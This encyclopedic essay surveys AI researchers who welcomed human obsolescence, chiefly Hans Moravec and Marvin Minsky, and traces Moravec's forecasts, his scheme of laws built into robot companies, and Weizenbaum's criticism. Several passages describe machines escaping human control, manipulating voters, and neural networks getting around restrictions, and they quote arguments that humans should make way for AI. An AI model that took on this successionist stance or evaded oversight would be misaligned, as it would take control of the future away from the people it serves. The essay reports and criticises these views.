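# AI researchers who welcomed human obsolescence, from Moravec, Minsky and de Garis to the 2020s

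## What it means to welcome human obsolescence

Since the 1980s, a few artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have held that machines will surpass and displace humans, and that this would be good. Human obsolescence is the state in which machines do everything humans do, and do it better, so that nothing important depends on humans. Succession is the transfer of control over the future from humans to machines, whether or not humans survive. Either could happen without the other. In the 2020s, some people with such views worked at or near frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models). During that decade, the belief that succession would be good, and that people should help it along or at least not resist it, became known as "AI successionism", a label that some of its targets dispute.

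Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed human obsolescence in an interview with Wired magazine (Platt, 1995, *Superhumanism*). He expected that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. Robots in space would then evolve beyond human control and eventually want the Earth for their own purposes. He did not think humanity would last long after that, and he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". When Platt called this our demise, Moravec rejected the word. He said the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. He asked whether we really wanted more millennia of "the same old human soap opera". At the time, he was teaching a robot to find its way around a cluttered house, which he saw as the next step towards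 such machines.

### Four attitudes

Moravec did several things at once in that interview, but most people who discuss human obsolescence do only some of them. Four invented statements show the difference.

- Expecting it: "By 2100 machines will run the world."
- Accepting it: "By 2100 machines will run the world, and I shall not try to stop them."
- Welcoming it: "A world in the hands of machines would be better than this one."
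- Working to bring it about: "I spend my days building the machines that will take over."

Expecting machines to supersede humans is a forecast. Trends in computing power bear on whether it is right, but the forecaster's hopes do not. Someone who says "Machines will run the world by 2100 unless we smash them now" is nearly as confident a forecaster as Moravec but wants the opposite outcome.

Acceptance is more ambiguous, because people decline to resist for two different reasons. Some think resistance is useless and would have to reconsider if a treaty or ban worked, while others think it is wrong and would only be angered by a ban that worked. Moravec sounded like one of the first group when he told Platt that people such as himself were mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, and that those who disliked the boulder would get used to it.

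Welcoming human obsolescence means judging that it would be good. A person can hold that view while doubting that it will ever happen, and can attach conditions to it, for instance that the machines be conscious or that nobody die in the process.

Working towards human obsolescence doesn't show that a person welcomes it. An engineer might be frightened by the AI they are building, but build it because somebody worse will if they don't. That engineer does more to bring succession about than a philosopher who longs for it but has never written code.

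Reports often group together different attitudes to human obsolescence. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* places Moravec, the Google co-founder Larry Page, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, on one spectrum of "pro-extinctionism". But the people it quotes hold different positions. Schmidhuber accepts that humans will not remain the crown of creation, says "that's okay", and finds some consolation in the grandeur of the process. Sutton calls succession inevitable and says that we should not resist it. Page goes further and calls digital life natural and desirable. Moravec, writing about himself in 1989, "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has entered its last century, and then suggests how to help. Some accelerationists deny wanting to replace anybody. The article suggests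 that these denials are marketing and cites statements from the movement's leading figure as support, but a denial that may be insincere is not an endorsement.

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an older critical essay in The New Atlantis, separates predicting human obsolescence from advocating it, and finds the advocacy much more remarkable. It also notes that advocates often blur the two. They say that the end of biological humanity is an evolutionary imperative, or that if "we" do not build the machines then "they" will, as if inevitability made it pointless to ask whether the outcome would be good. The essay replies that as long as people can still refuse or set limits, they have to ask what good the replacement would achieve. This seems right, even for someone who thinks refusal very unlikely, because the likelihood of an outcome is no evidence that it should happen.

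### Three outcomes

The word "obsolescence" also leaves open what becomes of the humans. They might live on in retirement, change into something else, or die out, and Moravec predicted all three, in that order.

*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes robots that improve through four generations of about a decade each, reaching general human competence around 2040. They take over industry, and wages disappear. Voters respond by taxing the robot companies and paying out the money through social security, with the retirement age falling gradually towards birth. Moravec calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". In this phase humans keep the vote and deny it to the machines, and the law requires companies to build obedience into their robots' motives. People are therefore obsolete as workers but still in charge, so the machines have not succeeded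 them. The reverse is just as easy to imagine, with machines ruling and keeping humans fed and housed as we do dogs.

The second possibility is merger, in which humans join with machines through implants or uploading, so that the successors are altered humans. Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Moravec described one method to Platt, in which a robot surgeon peels away a conscious patient's brain slice by slice, simulating the neurons of each slice as it goes, until the skull is empty and the mind is running in the machine. In the 1994 essay, he would let people on Earth perfect their biology only within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human, including the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth, in return for a severance payment and complete freedom in space. The one who leaves may not be the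 same person. The New Atlantis compares the converted mind to an adult, and its embodied original to the baby that the adult cannot remember having been.

The last stage is extinction. The converted humans and the orphaned robot companies (Moravec calls both "Exes") compete in space, and others are liable to eat any that falls behind and use its matter and useful thoughts for their own purposes. Moravec remarks that this may be the usual fate of humans who stay too long on Earth. He softened the point for Platt by adding that minds so powerful could easily reconstruct all of past humanity in simulation, and would probably want to.

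He offers two descriptions of the end state and does not choose between them. Humanity will have produced a worthy successor, or it will have transformed itself into something new, "depending on your point of view". The difference matters because a person can welcome one outcome without welcoming another. Someone who says "I look forward to the day when robots do all the work" has welcomed an end to human labor but has said nothing about human extinction. Classifying a speaker therefore requires knowing both their attitude and the outcome it applies to.

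### Butler, Turing and Good

People predicted human obsolescence long before they welcomed it. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared, Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern, and from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century to the pocket watch. He argued that usefulness to man shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals. He wrote that people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would be to machines what intellect had been to the human race. He concluded that our own creations would be the next rulers of the earth.

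In Butler's letter, the machines that succeed us have no evil passions, avarice or regrets. He predicts that man will become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will probably be better off tame than wild. The machines will treat us kindly because they need us, above all to reproduce. Yet Butler then calls for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine of every sort. He adds that if anyone objects that this is no longer possible, that only proves our servitude has begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, since the whole letter is half a joke. But it clearly takes the position that humans should fight their supersession, even though it is coming and might be pleasant. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants destroy most of their machines.

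Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, discussed the idea in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) describes a machine that learns from a schoolmaster, who has one key to signal pleasure and another to signal pain. He then supposes, "for the sake of argument", that such machines are possible and considers the consequences. Intellectuals would fear for their jobs, probably mistakenly, since they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. But the machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage we should have to expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*. He ends the talk there, without saying whether this would be good or bad.

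Turing is more forthcoming in the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May. He says that even if we could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compares the danger to that of being superseded by the pig or the rat. The danger from machines is remote, he says, but much nearer, and can certainly "give us anxiety". *Mocking AI Panic*, an essay of 2015, offers a more cheerful reading, stressing that *Erewhon* is a satire and that Turing mentioned it approvingly. His tone is light, but the words "danger" and "anxiety" suggest that he was not looking forward to being superseded. Yet he lists the anxiety among people's irrational reasons for resisting the idea of a thinking machine, and he closes by recommending the attempt to build one, because it should help us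 find out how we ourselves think. Turing foresaw supersession and favoured the research that might lead to it, but he did not welcome it in either talk.

I. J. Good comes closer to looking like an enthusiast. He was a British statistician who had worked under Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention man need ever make.

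People tend to leave off the second half of that famous sentence, which requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, restores the clause and reads the essay as the work of a man who had seen computers help to win one war and hoped that a better computer might save humanity from the next. On this reading, which the essay's opening sentence supports, Good welcomed the machine as a servant and wanted the intelligence explosion for the sake of human survival, not because it would make humans obsolete.

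His other writings bear this out, with one exception. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, collects several of them in a timeline. In 1959 Good wrote that the explosion would end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity want is now called alignment. In 1970 he considered a world in which men had become redundant and finally extinct. The society of machines would carry on in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious, it would be pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest. He put the value of this "zombie world" at zero. He added that many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, had a value below zero, so the zombie world would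 be preferable to them. Good was ranking two bad outcomes, hardly welcoming either, but he measured a future without people on the same scale as a human one and made its value depend on whether the machines have experiences. People who later argued for succession would need both steps.

Good ended up a pessimist. Barrat found a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, at the age of eighty-two. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought that we were lemmings, and that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

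### The three researchers

Over the following decades some researchers in the field began to say that the handover itself would be good, which none of these three had said. Moravec, who helped establish Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute in 1980, made his case in the book *Mind Children* (1988). The title is his name for intelligent machines, which he saw as the offspring of human minds and culture. In *Human Culture* (Moravec 1989), he called the process a "genetic takeover", meaning that culture and machines were replacing genes as the carriers of heredity.

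Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was one of the most respected researchers in the field. He co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later also worked at its Media Laboratory. He was mainly interested in merging humans with machines. In a 1994 Scientific American article, he argued that we will have to change our bodies and brains to live longer and improve our minds.

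Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher, spent most of the 1990s trying to build an artificial brain at a research institute near Kyoto, and later held university posts in Utah and China. He coined the word "artilect", from "artificial intellect", for a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. He wanted artilects built, though he thought they might turn on us.

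## Hans Moravec and machines as the children of human minds

Moravec presented the genetic takeover argument at a workshop on artificial life in Los Alamos, New Mexico, in September 1987, and published *Mind Children* the following year. He restated the argument in papers through the early 1990s and in a second book, *Robot* (1999). Some of the numbers changed, but the argument barely did. He held that culture evolves faster than genes, that machines will become able to carry culture without us, that competition makes this unavoidable, and that the result will be offspring humanity can be proud of. Only the last claim, about pride, is a value judgement, and someone could accept the others and still dread the outcome.

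### Two kinds of heredity

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) starts from the fact that people inherit both through DNA and through culture, which passes from mind to mind by example, language, books and, recently, machines. He told Platt that evolution is "the selection and growth of information, transmitted from one generation to the next", a definition that does not require DNA. A better way of chipping flint, for example, spreads through a population much as a gene for thicker fur does.

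Culture evolves much faster than biology. In *Escape Velocity*, the opening chapter of *Robot*, Moravec (1998) sets a picture of a Latooka village beside one of Manhattan, and a stone axe beside a microprocessor. Our ancestors adapted biologically to the village and the axe over more than a million years, but culture produced Manhattan and the microprocessor far too fast for biology to follow. Moravec isn't surprised that people find the mismatch uncomfortable. He told Platt that city dwellers earning a living among millions of strangers reminded him of animals performing circus tricks.

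People have coped by moving work out of their own heads. Moravec's 1991 list of the devices they used includes the division of labour, poetry (an aid to memory), schooling, written records and, lately, machines that do some of our thinking entirely without us. He thinks the cultural part of a human being already contains far more information than the biological part. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood have since argued something similar, as the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* reports. They say culture solves problems much faster than genetic evolution does and is overtaking genes as the main force shaping our species. But they are writing about how culture changes people, and it could go on doing that indefinitely while still needing them.

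Culture has always depended on human brains and hands, but Moravec expects that dependence to end. A cookbook preserves a recipe, but a person still has to cook the dinner. A robot that could see, handle things and reason as well as a person could store the recipe, cook the dinner, and build and teach the next robot. With that robot, he writes, our cultural side "can exist on its own, free of biological limits". Genes would survive, at least in libraries, but little would depend on them. He calls such machines the children of our minds because they learn our skills, share our goals and take their shape from our values.

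Moravec argued that competition would keep anyone from stopping machines from replacing humans. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he put the point of no return about 10,000 years ago, when the first farming civilisations began to compete with one another. A company that keeps its old machines loses to one that buys better ones, and the same is true of countries. He said we would do better to "roll with the punch" and steer. A war against the machines would be a war against society, and he thought few people would bother to fight one while society was offering them more wealth for less work. To Platt he described the same process as a matter of free choice. People will choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and later to one that claims to be conscious. Both accounts can be true, since people can make each purchase freely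 without anyone choosing the overall result.

An interviewer for Robot Books asked Moravec whether we would have failed as a race if the world went on with nobody here to see it. "Who knew there was going to be a test!?" he replied. He did not think that even species that died out without descendants had failed. But he called producing artificial offspring that far surpass us "the most exalted role I can imagine the human race playing", and said that by his standards we would be tragic failures if we chose to stagnate within our present limits. He explained that he finds the evolution of life the most interesting thing around and wants it to continue with the utmost vigour. His welcome of human obsolescence rests entirely on this openly stated preference, so someone who finds people the most interesting thing around could accept all his facts about genes, culture and competition and still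 reject his conclusion.

Moravec gave Platt another reason, which depends less on taste. Sooner or later, he said, we will face something we can't deal with, such as an ice age, an unstable sun, an incurable disease or a large comet, and beings who had changed themselves radically would survive it. This is a good argument for having hardier descendants, but it supports replacing people only if the machines already count as us.

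The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, misquotes Moravec as writing that displacement by robots is "the best thing we could hope for". Those words are Platt's summary of Moravec's view, though Moravec's own words in the 1998 interview are hardly milder.

### How much computing a brain takes

Moravec's forecasts grew out of a disagreement with John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and supervised his doctorate at Stanford, over how much computing power human-level intelligence requires. McCarthy believed that the right program could achieve it on a 1960s mainframe, which executed about a million instructions a second. Moravec thought it would take ten million times that speed. In April 2026, in his first interview in many years, he said that this disagreement, more than anything else, led him to write for the public. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了*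 (2026) is a Chinese account of the interview.

Moravec's evidence came from robots. By the early 1970s programs could do geometry and calculus about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. His own robot needed five hours to travel 90 feet and failed to arrive one time in four. He concluded that perceiving and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that we overlook this because every person and most animals can do them. Evolution worked on these abilities for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

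To put a number on the hard part, he needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job he knew how to program. He chose the retina, whose circuitry detects edges and motion, because he had spent years writing software that did the same for robots. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, an article of 1999, gives the steps:

- The retina handles about a million tiny regions of the image, each performing about 10 detections a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
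- Efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- The brain weighs 1,500 grams and the retina's processing circuitry 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000.
- 75,000 × 1,000 MIPS is 75 million MIPS. He rounds this up to 100 million, which is 100 trillion instructions a second.

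In his papers of the early 1990s, Moravec had started from the same billion for the retina but estimated that the brain was only ten thousand times as demanding, which gives 10 trillion. His later figure is ten times higher.

Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of ten, but this had little effect on when he expected machines to match it. He had found that for most of the twentieth century machine calculation improved a thousandfold every twenty years, which amounts to a doubling every two. At that pace, a tenfold error would move the date by less than seven years and a hundredfold error by only about thirteen, so a crude method was good enough for his purpose.

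Moravec was also cautious about the growth rate. In 1999 he wrote that a typical personal computer fell short of the brain by a factor of at least a million, and that closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years at the present pace. By his own account, computing power per dollar had doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at the 1990s rate, 30 at the 1980s rate and 40 at the earlier rate.

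Moravec knew the arithmetic could not prove that somebody would find the program. He said it would count against him if robots with enough computing power for a whole brain still could not manage some animal or human skill, because brains must then have something that computers lack. He saw no sign of such a missing principle.

### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected to develop the software by adding abilities to machines a few at a time, in the order in which they had evolved. The table gives the schedule from his 1994 essay, with the computing power he assigned to each generation and the revised figures he published in 1999.

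| Generation | Decade | MIPS (1994) | MIPS (1999) | Comparable animal | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Lizard | General-purpose seeing, handling and moving |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learning by reward and punishment |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Monkey | Rehearsal in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

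*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) lists 3,000,000 MIPS for the fourth, human-class generation of robots. This must be a slip, because it breaks the roughly thirtyfold steps between generations and would give those robots less than a third of the computing power Moravec thought a human brain needed.

In the 1991 paper he explains the differences between generations of robots with the example of a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot bangs its elbow on the cabinet every time, and the owner has to find it another place to work or ask the manufacturer for a fix. A second-generation program contains alternatives for each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left. Each alternative has a weight that falls after a collision and rises after a success, so the robot eventually switches hands. A third-generation robot first runs through the recipe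 many times in simulation, adjusts the weights after every simulated collision, and gets it right when it cooks for real. The fourth generation adds a reasoning program that draws on the simulation. A robot of this kind could take an instruction as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot" and work out the details.

Moravec's predicted date for human-level machines had slipped badly before he published this schedule. He told Platt that in the 1970s he had thought an array of cheap microcomputers might reach human level by the mid-1980s. Around 1978 he recalculated and decided it would take another twenty years and a supercomputer. He then collected and plotted about a hundred data points on past computers, and from 1988 his predictions were much steadier.

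Moravec's forecasts were not perfectly steady, and Robot Books' interviewer teased him about it in November 1998. *Mind Children* had put human-level robots forty years away, and ten years later they were still forty years away. The interviewer asked whether this would be like fusion power. In his answer, Moravec separated the computers from the robots. The year when sufficient computing power would arrive had moved closer, from 2030 in *Mind Children* to about 2025 in *Robot*. In the meantime he had raised his estimate of the power required to the top of his earlier range, and cut the price at which a robot's computer became commercially viable from $10,000 to $1,000. Together these changes required about a hundred times as much computing per dollar, which would have delayed the date by about thirteen years at the old rate of progress. Computers had improved fast enough to make up for that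 delay and bring the date forward by five years.

Moravec allowed ten years for each generation of robots, a pace he called leisurely. He guessed that the job would take another forty years if it were left to him, though vigorous young developers might manage it in under thirty. Between 1988 and 1999 he moved his date for the hardware five years earlier, while his date for a robot with human abilities settled at 2040, about a decade later than the one the interviewer remembered.

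Moravec's forecast for computing has held up, and Gwern calls it remarkably accurate, but his forecasts for robots have done worse. In 1999 he expected human-sized machines that could do almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010. In 2026 he told his visitor that the newest in a long line of household robot vacuums was the first to do what he had expected of one in the 1980s. He had expected reasoning to come last, but it came first, in language models without bodies. These models are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Although Moravec had worked along the corridor from Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop neural networks, in 1991 he listed them among the well-publicised "fads" of the 1980s. By 1993 he was willing to use them to tune a robot's behaviour. He admitted to Huxiu's source that he had not foreseen reasoning arriving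 this way, but he thought the overall schedule was broadly on track and that it wouldn't take long.

Moravec's mistake about order barely weakens his prediction of a genetic takeover, which only requires machines that can carry culture, however they acquire it. It considerably weakens his plan for what happens to people, which assumed that engineers would write the machines' motives themselves.

### The long retirement

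In Moravec's forecast, mass unemployment comes first, and he explains it as a break in the circulation of money. A service economy works because farmers and factory workers pay for haircuts, and hairdressers use the money to buy food. Robots don't get haircuts, so as they replace people on farms and in factories, money piles up in the automated industries and stops circulating. In what he calls "the ridiculous extreme", robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford.

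Shareholders would still have an income, since a company can replace its workers but not its owners. Everyone else would live by selling services to them, as townspeople once did to the gentry. Moravec doubted that a majority with votes and plenty of spare time would put up with this for long. In the early 1980s James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec's pension from birth would do much the same by expanding social security, which already moved money from workers to the retired. He insisted on the word "pension" for its symbolism.

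To judge whether people would be miserable without work, Moravec looked for places where others already did most of it. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had spread oil wealth widely among their citizens within a generation. Foreign workers did the jobs he expected robots to do, and most citizens seemed happy to live their lives. Switzerland was rich, stable and a little dull, and few Swiss wanted it otherwise. Hunter-gatherers in a good climate could feed themselves for several days with an afternoon's berry-picking. He foresaw "lazier Switzerlands" in which large cities and countries would lose their purpose and people would sort themselves into tribes, some imitating an earlier century and others adopting customs too strange to predict. His examples are cheerful, but they are real societies, and he does not claim that everyone in them flourishes.

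All this depends on the companies continuing to pay. The law already lets a corporation own property and make contracts, and lets competitors or courts put it out of business, so Moravec saw no need to invent a new legal status for companies without people in them. He had few qualms about denying even very superior machines the vote and keeping them in what he called "disenfranchised bondage". He argued that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance, because people inherit needs that conflict with servitude, but an engineer can build a robot to enjoy the role.

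Moravec also described how to build the mind of a robot company. It would have powerful modules for planning and simulation, and separate, much simpler modules that score possible outcomes as good or bad. Whoever writes the scoring modules decides what goals the planning modules pursue. Moravec would fill the scoring modules with a long version of Isaac Asimov's "Laws of Robotics", the rules in Asimov's science fiction that forbid robots to harm people, and perhaps with the entire body of corporate law, including human rights and antitrust provisions. Companies with such minds would have no desire to cheat, but they might still find creative readings of the law, so he allowed for a period of tuning. To control the occasional rogue, he proposed "police" clauses, which would make law-abiding companies withhold services from it or suppress it by force, and antitrust clauses, which would break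 up any company that grew too large.

Moravec worked out this alignment scheme in some detail years before the field took its present form, and it is part of the same vision as the "swift and painless" takeover. He looked forward to at least several decades in which machines would do all the work and people would stay in charge. In his papers, he dated this retirement to "around 2050" and the machines of the solar system to "2100 and beyond".

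### Whether the control could last

Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to repair the damage when robots broke the first, and that the arrangement still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec said. He thought everything would depend on how people made it, and he expected that drafting the laws would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

Moravec held that nobody can stop the evolution of machines but that people can steer it. His own argument from competition gives more reason to doubt the steering than he allowed. A company that pays heavy taxes, refuses profitable work on principle and submits to being broken up will grow more slowly than its less restricted rivals. Moravec made a similar point about space, where he expected machines to develop faster than in "Earth's tame economy" because the frontier was less restricted. On Earth, too, he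 expected tribes that taxed too heavily to drive their companies away, which he considered a useful lesson in modesty. But a tribe could attract companies with looser laws as well as with lower taxes. The police clauses would restrain the resulting outlaws only if most of the world wrote them into its companies and kept them there. That would require a worldwide agreement to give up a competitive advantage, which is the kind of agreement he thought had been impossible for 10,000 years.

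People could also lose control of the companies by coming under their influence. In the 1993 paper, companies compete for customers by building ever more accurate models of human psychology. Their superintelligences, "just doing their job", look into the workings of human minds and steer them with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". The customers are also the voters whose taxes and laws hold the companies in check. Moravec does not mention this connection, and he left the passage out of the shorter 1994 version.

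In the escape that Moravec did describe, high taxes drive large installations off the Earth, and companies competing for jaded customers need to do research too big or too dangerous to do here. A company sends a small seed colony to an asteroid, where it grows into a research division. When the parent company fails, the division is left alone, far from voters and taxes, and its built-in laws seldom apply. It keeps redesigning itself, and the laws matter less each time. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but he did not expect it to hold for ever.

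Moravec had some hope that human decency would outlast human control. He thought that a reputation for honesty would be very valuable among immortals with perfect memories, and that the machines would keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles even as their designs constantly changed. Much of the old corporate law might survive in these constitutions. But he also wrote that entities whose constitutions work badly will die out and that the rest will evolve "by Darwinian processes", so decency would last only as long as it helped the machines survive.

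Competition of this kind favours small, fast minds that waste no matter. In the Wired interview, Moravec described the machines of the solar system fusing into a glowing region of space, active below the scale of atoms and expanding towards the Earth. In *Robot* he called the expanding sphere of pure computation the "mind fire" and predicted that everything would eventually turn into it. He also expected such minds to run simulations of past humanity. He argued that if there are many simulated copies of our world and at most one original, we are almost certainly living in a copy, which would mean that the takeover has already happened.

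In 2026, aged 77, Moravec gave up the part of the plan that kept people in charge. Huxiu reports that he had pictured a gentle handover from parent to child when he believed that people would decide every nuance of the machines' motives and write it into their code. But engineers train neural networks, and the motives come out of the training. He said the way these networks already get around restrictions showed that controlling their motives would not work very well, and that we would have to make way for them in any case. One of Gwern's questions for him was whether internalised law for robot corporations still looked like a plausible alignment scheme, and this remark amounts to a no. He did not withdraw his welcome of the machines, so it can't have depended on a long period of human control as much as his papers of the 1990s suggest.

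### Weizenbaum's charge

Several readers of *Mind Children* were appalled. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in an essay about Moravec's ideas for The New York Review of Books, and *Robot* later helped alarm the computer scientist Bill Joy into writing an essay. The harshest critic was Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT who had written ELIZA, an early chatbot, and then turned against much of his field. He told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

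Weizenbaum had an argument behind the comparison, which is easy to dismiss as abuse because Moravec hated nobody, proposed to harm nobody and wanted everyone to have a pension. Weizenbaum put his argument to Moravec in a debate in Germany, before an audience that was plainly on Weizenbaum's side. As Moravec remembers it, Weizenbaum said they were basically discussing the genocide of biological humans. The passage from *Mind Children* quoted at the head of The New Atlantis' essay shows what Weizenbaum meant. In it, Moravec presents as good news a world in which a tide of cultural change has swept away the human race, "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

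Moravec has given two inconsistent replies to this criticism. He told Platt that there would be no extinction, because the robots would be our children. In 2026 he recalled that his response to Weizenbaum at the time had been to think that no species lasts for ever. In that response he accepted that humans would go extinct and denied only that this would be unusual.

The reply that the machines would be our children has some force. People don't call it a catastrophe that everyone alive in 1850 is now dead, since they left descendants who kept much of what they cared about. But those descendants did not kill them, and in Moravec's own account of the solar system, slower beings, including ancestors, are liable to be eaten. Huxiu describes this as a limit to Moravec's calm. He thought an Oedipal conflict might be unavoidable, in which robots evolve in space and come back to destroy what is left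 of their biological ancestors. He did not long for it, though it doesn't seem to have troubled him much. The comparison to a family is also odd at the start, when the humans hold the machines in bondage and live off their earnings.

The reply about species is weaker. Every species dies out eventually, but so does every person, and that is no defence to a charge of murder. Weizenbaum was accusing people of planning to bring about humanity's end. To answer him, Moravec would have to show either that nobody is bringing it about, which his argument from competition was meant to show, or that what follows is worth the loss. He believed both. He was sure enough of the first to compare himself to a mosquito pushing at a boulder, yet he also told Platt that pushing things in this direction was the most productive use of his time and his purpose in life.

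## Marvin Minsky and the replacement of the human brain

Weizenbaum's talk of genocide fits Marvin Minsky less well than it fits Moravec, because Minsky expected people to become machines rather than be replaced by them. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) begins with old age. Minsky quotes Benjamin Franklin's rhyme about becoming healthy, wealthy and wise, and remarks that people often lose their health before they gain wealth and wisdom. He proposes replacing worn-out organs with artificial ones, then adding to the brain, and eventually replacing it too. He cheerfully says that this means "making ourselves into machines".

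### Why the body wears out

The average human life lasted about 22 years in ancient Rome, about 50 in the developed countries of 1900, and about 75 when Minsky wrote. He took these figures from Roy Walford, a pathologist at the University of California, Los Angeles. The longest lives had hardly changed and still ended near 115. Minsky argued that natural selection favours whoever leaves the most descendants, which rewards early reproduction and does little for parents whose young can manage alone. One species of Mediterranean octopus stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, but with a certain gland removed it keeps eating and lives twice as long. Humans live almost twice as long as other primates, perhaps because their helpless infants needed grandparents as well as parents.

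Minsky did not think that genetics would extend human life much further. He guessed that a hundred or so genes might account for our longer lifespan compared with the chimpanzee's, but changing another hundred might not add another century. Every cell makes random chemical mistakes, and the body has no plan of itself to check them against. Many computers keep spare copies of their most critical programs and routinely compare them. Minsky supposed that no animal had evolved such a scheme because it would also stop mutation and so prevent the animal's descendants from adapting.

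Minsky therefore preferred replacing body parts. He saw the heart as a clever pump, muscles and bones as motors and beams, and the digestive system as a chemical reactor, so he expected engineers and surgeons to solve the problems of replacing all of them.

### How much a person can remember

Minsky thought a longer life would not be enough, because a brain is finite and must eventually reach the limit of what it can learn. He suspected that the species had already reached an intellectual plateau. He asked whether Einstein was a better scientist than Newton or Archimedes, and whether any recent playwright had surpassed Shakespeare or Euripides. These questions are poor evidence because they compare the best individuals of each age, and nobody would expect human brains to have improved noticeably in two thousand years. But collective knowledge has grown enormously in that time, through the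 cultural inheritance that Moravec thought was overtaking genes.

Minsky had better evidence about individuals. Thomas Landauer, of Bell Communications Research, had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and later took memory tests. Nobody managed to learn and retain more than about 2 bits per second for any extended period. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.) From this Minsky worked out the most that a person could learn in a lifetime:

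- Twelve hours a day is 43,200 seconds, so someone learning at the full rate would store 86,400 bits a day.
- Over 100 years, or 36,500 days, that makes about 3.2 billion bits, which Minsky rounds to three billion. A compact disc of 1994 could hold more.
- Shakespeare's complete works come to about 130 million bits. Learning them by heart would take 65 million seconds, a little over four years of twelve-hour days.

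The brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, so there would be about 30,000 for every bit.

Landauer's rate covers only what people can show in a memory test. Minsky concedes that the experiments don't much resemble real life and that nobody has a well-founded estimate for skills such as painting or skiing, though he sees no reason why the limit shouldn't apply to them. But a reader who can't recite a line of a novel may still think differently because of it. Three billion bits is a fair guess at how much a person could reproduce, but it is much less reliable as an estimate of how much an engineer would have to copy to duplicate that person.

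### Rebuilding the brain

Minsky proposed to start by adding to the existing brain. The brain has hundreds of specialised regions, and he expected researchers to look for ways to extend each one once they learned how it worked. They might connect the new parts through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two halves.

Replacing the whole brain would require knowing how each synapse relates to the two cells it connects, and how it responds to nearby hormones, electric fields and nutrients. Minsky argues that this is less hopeless than it sounds, because brains would not work if every minute detail mattered. Each system in an organism has generally evolved to be insensitive to most details of the smaller systems beneath it, so a copy needs only enough of each part's function to produce its important effects on other parts.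 He does not say how anyone would tell which effects are important, although the whole scheme depends on it.

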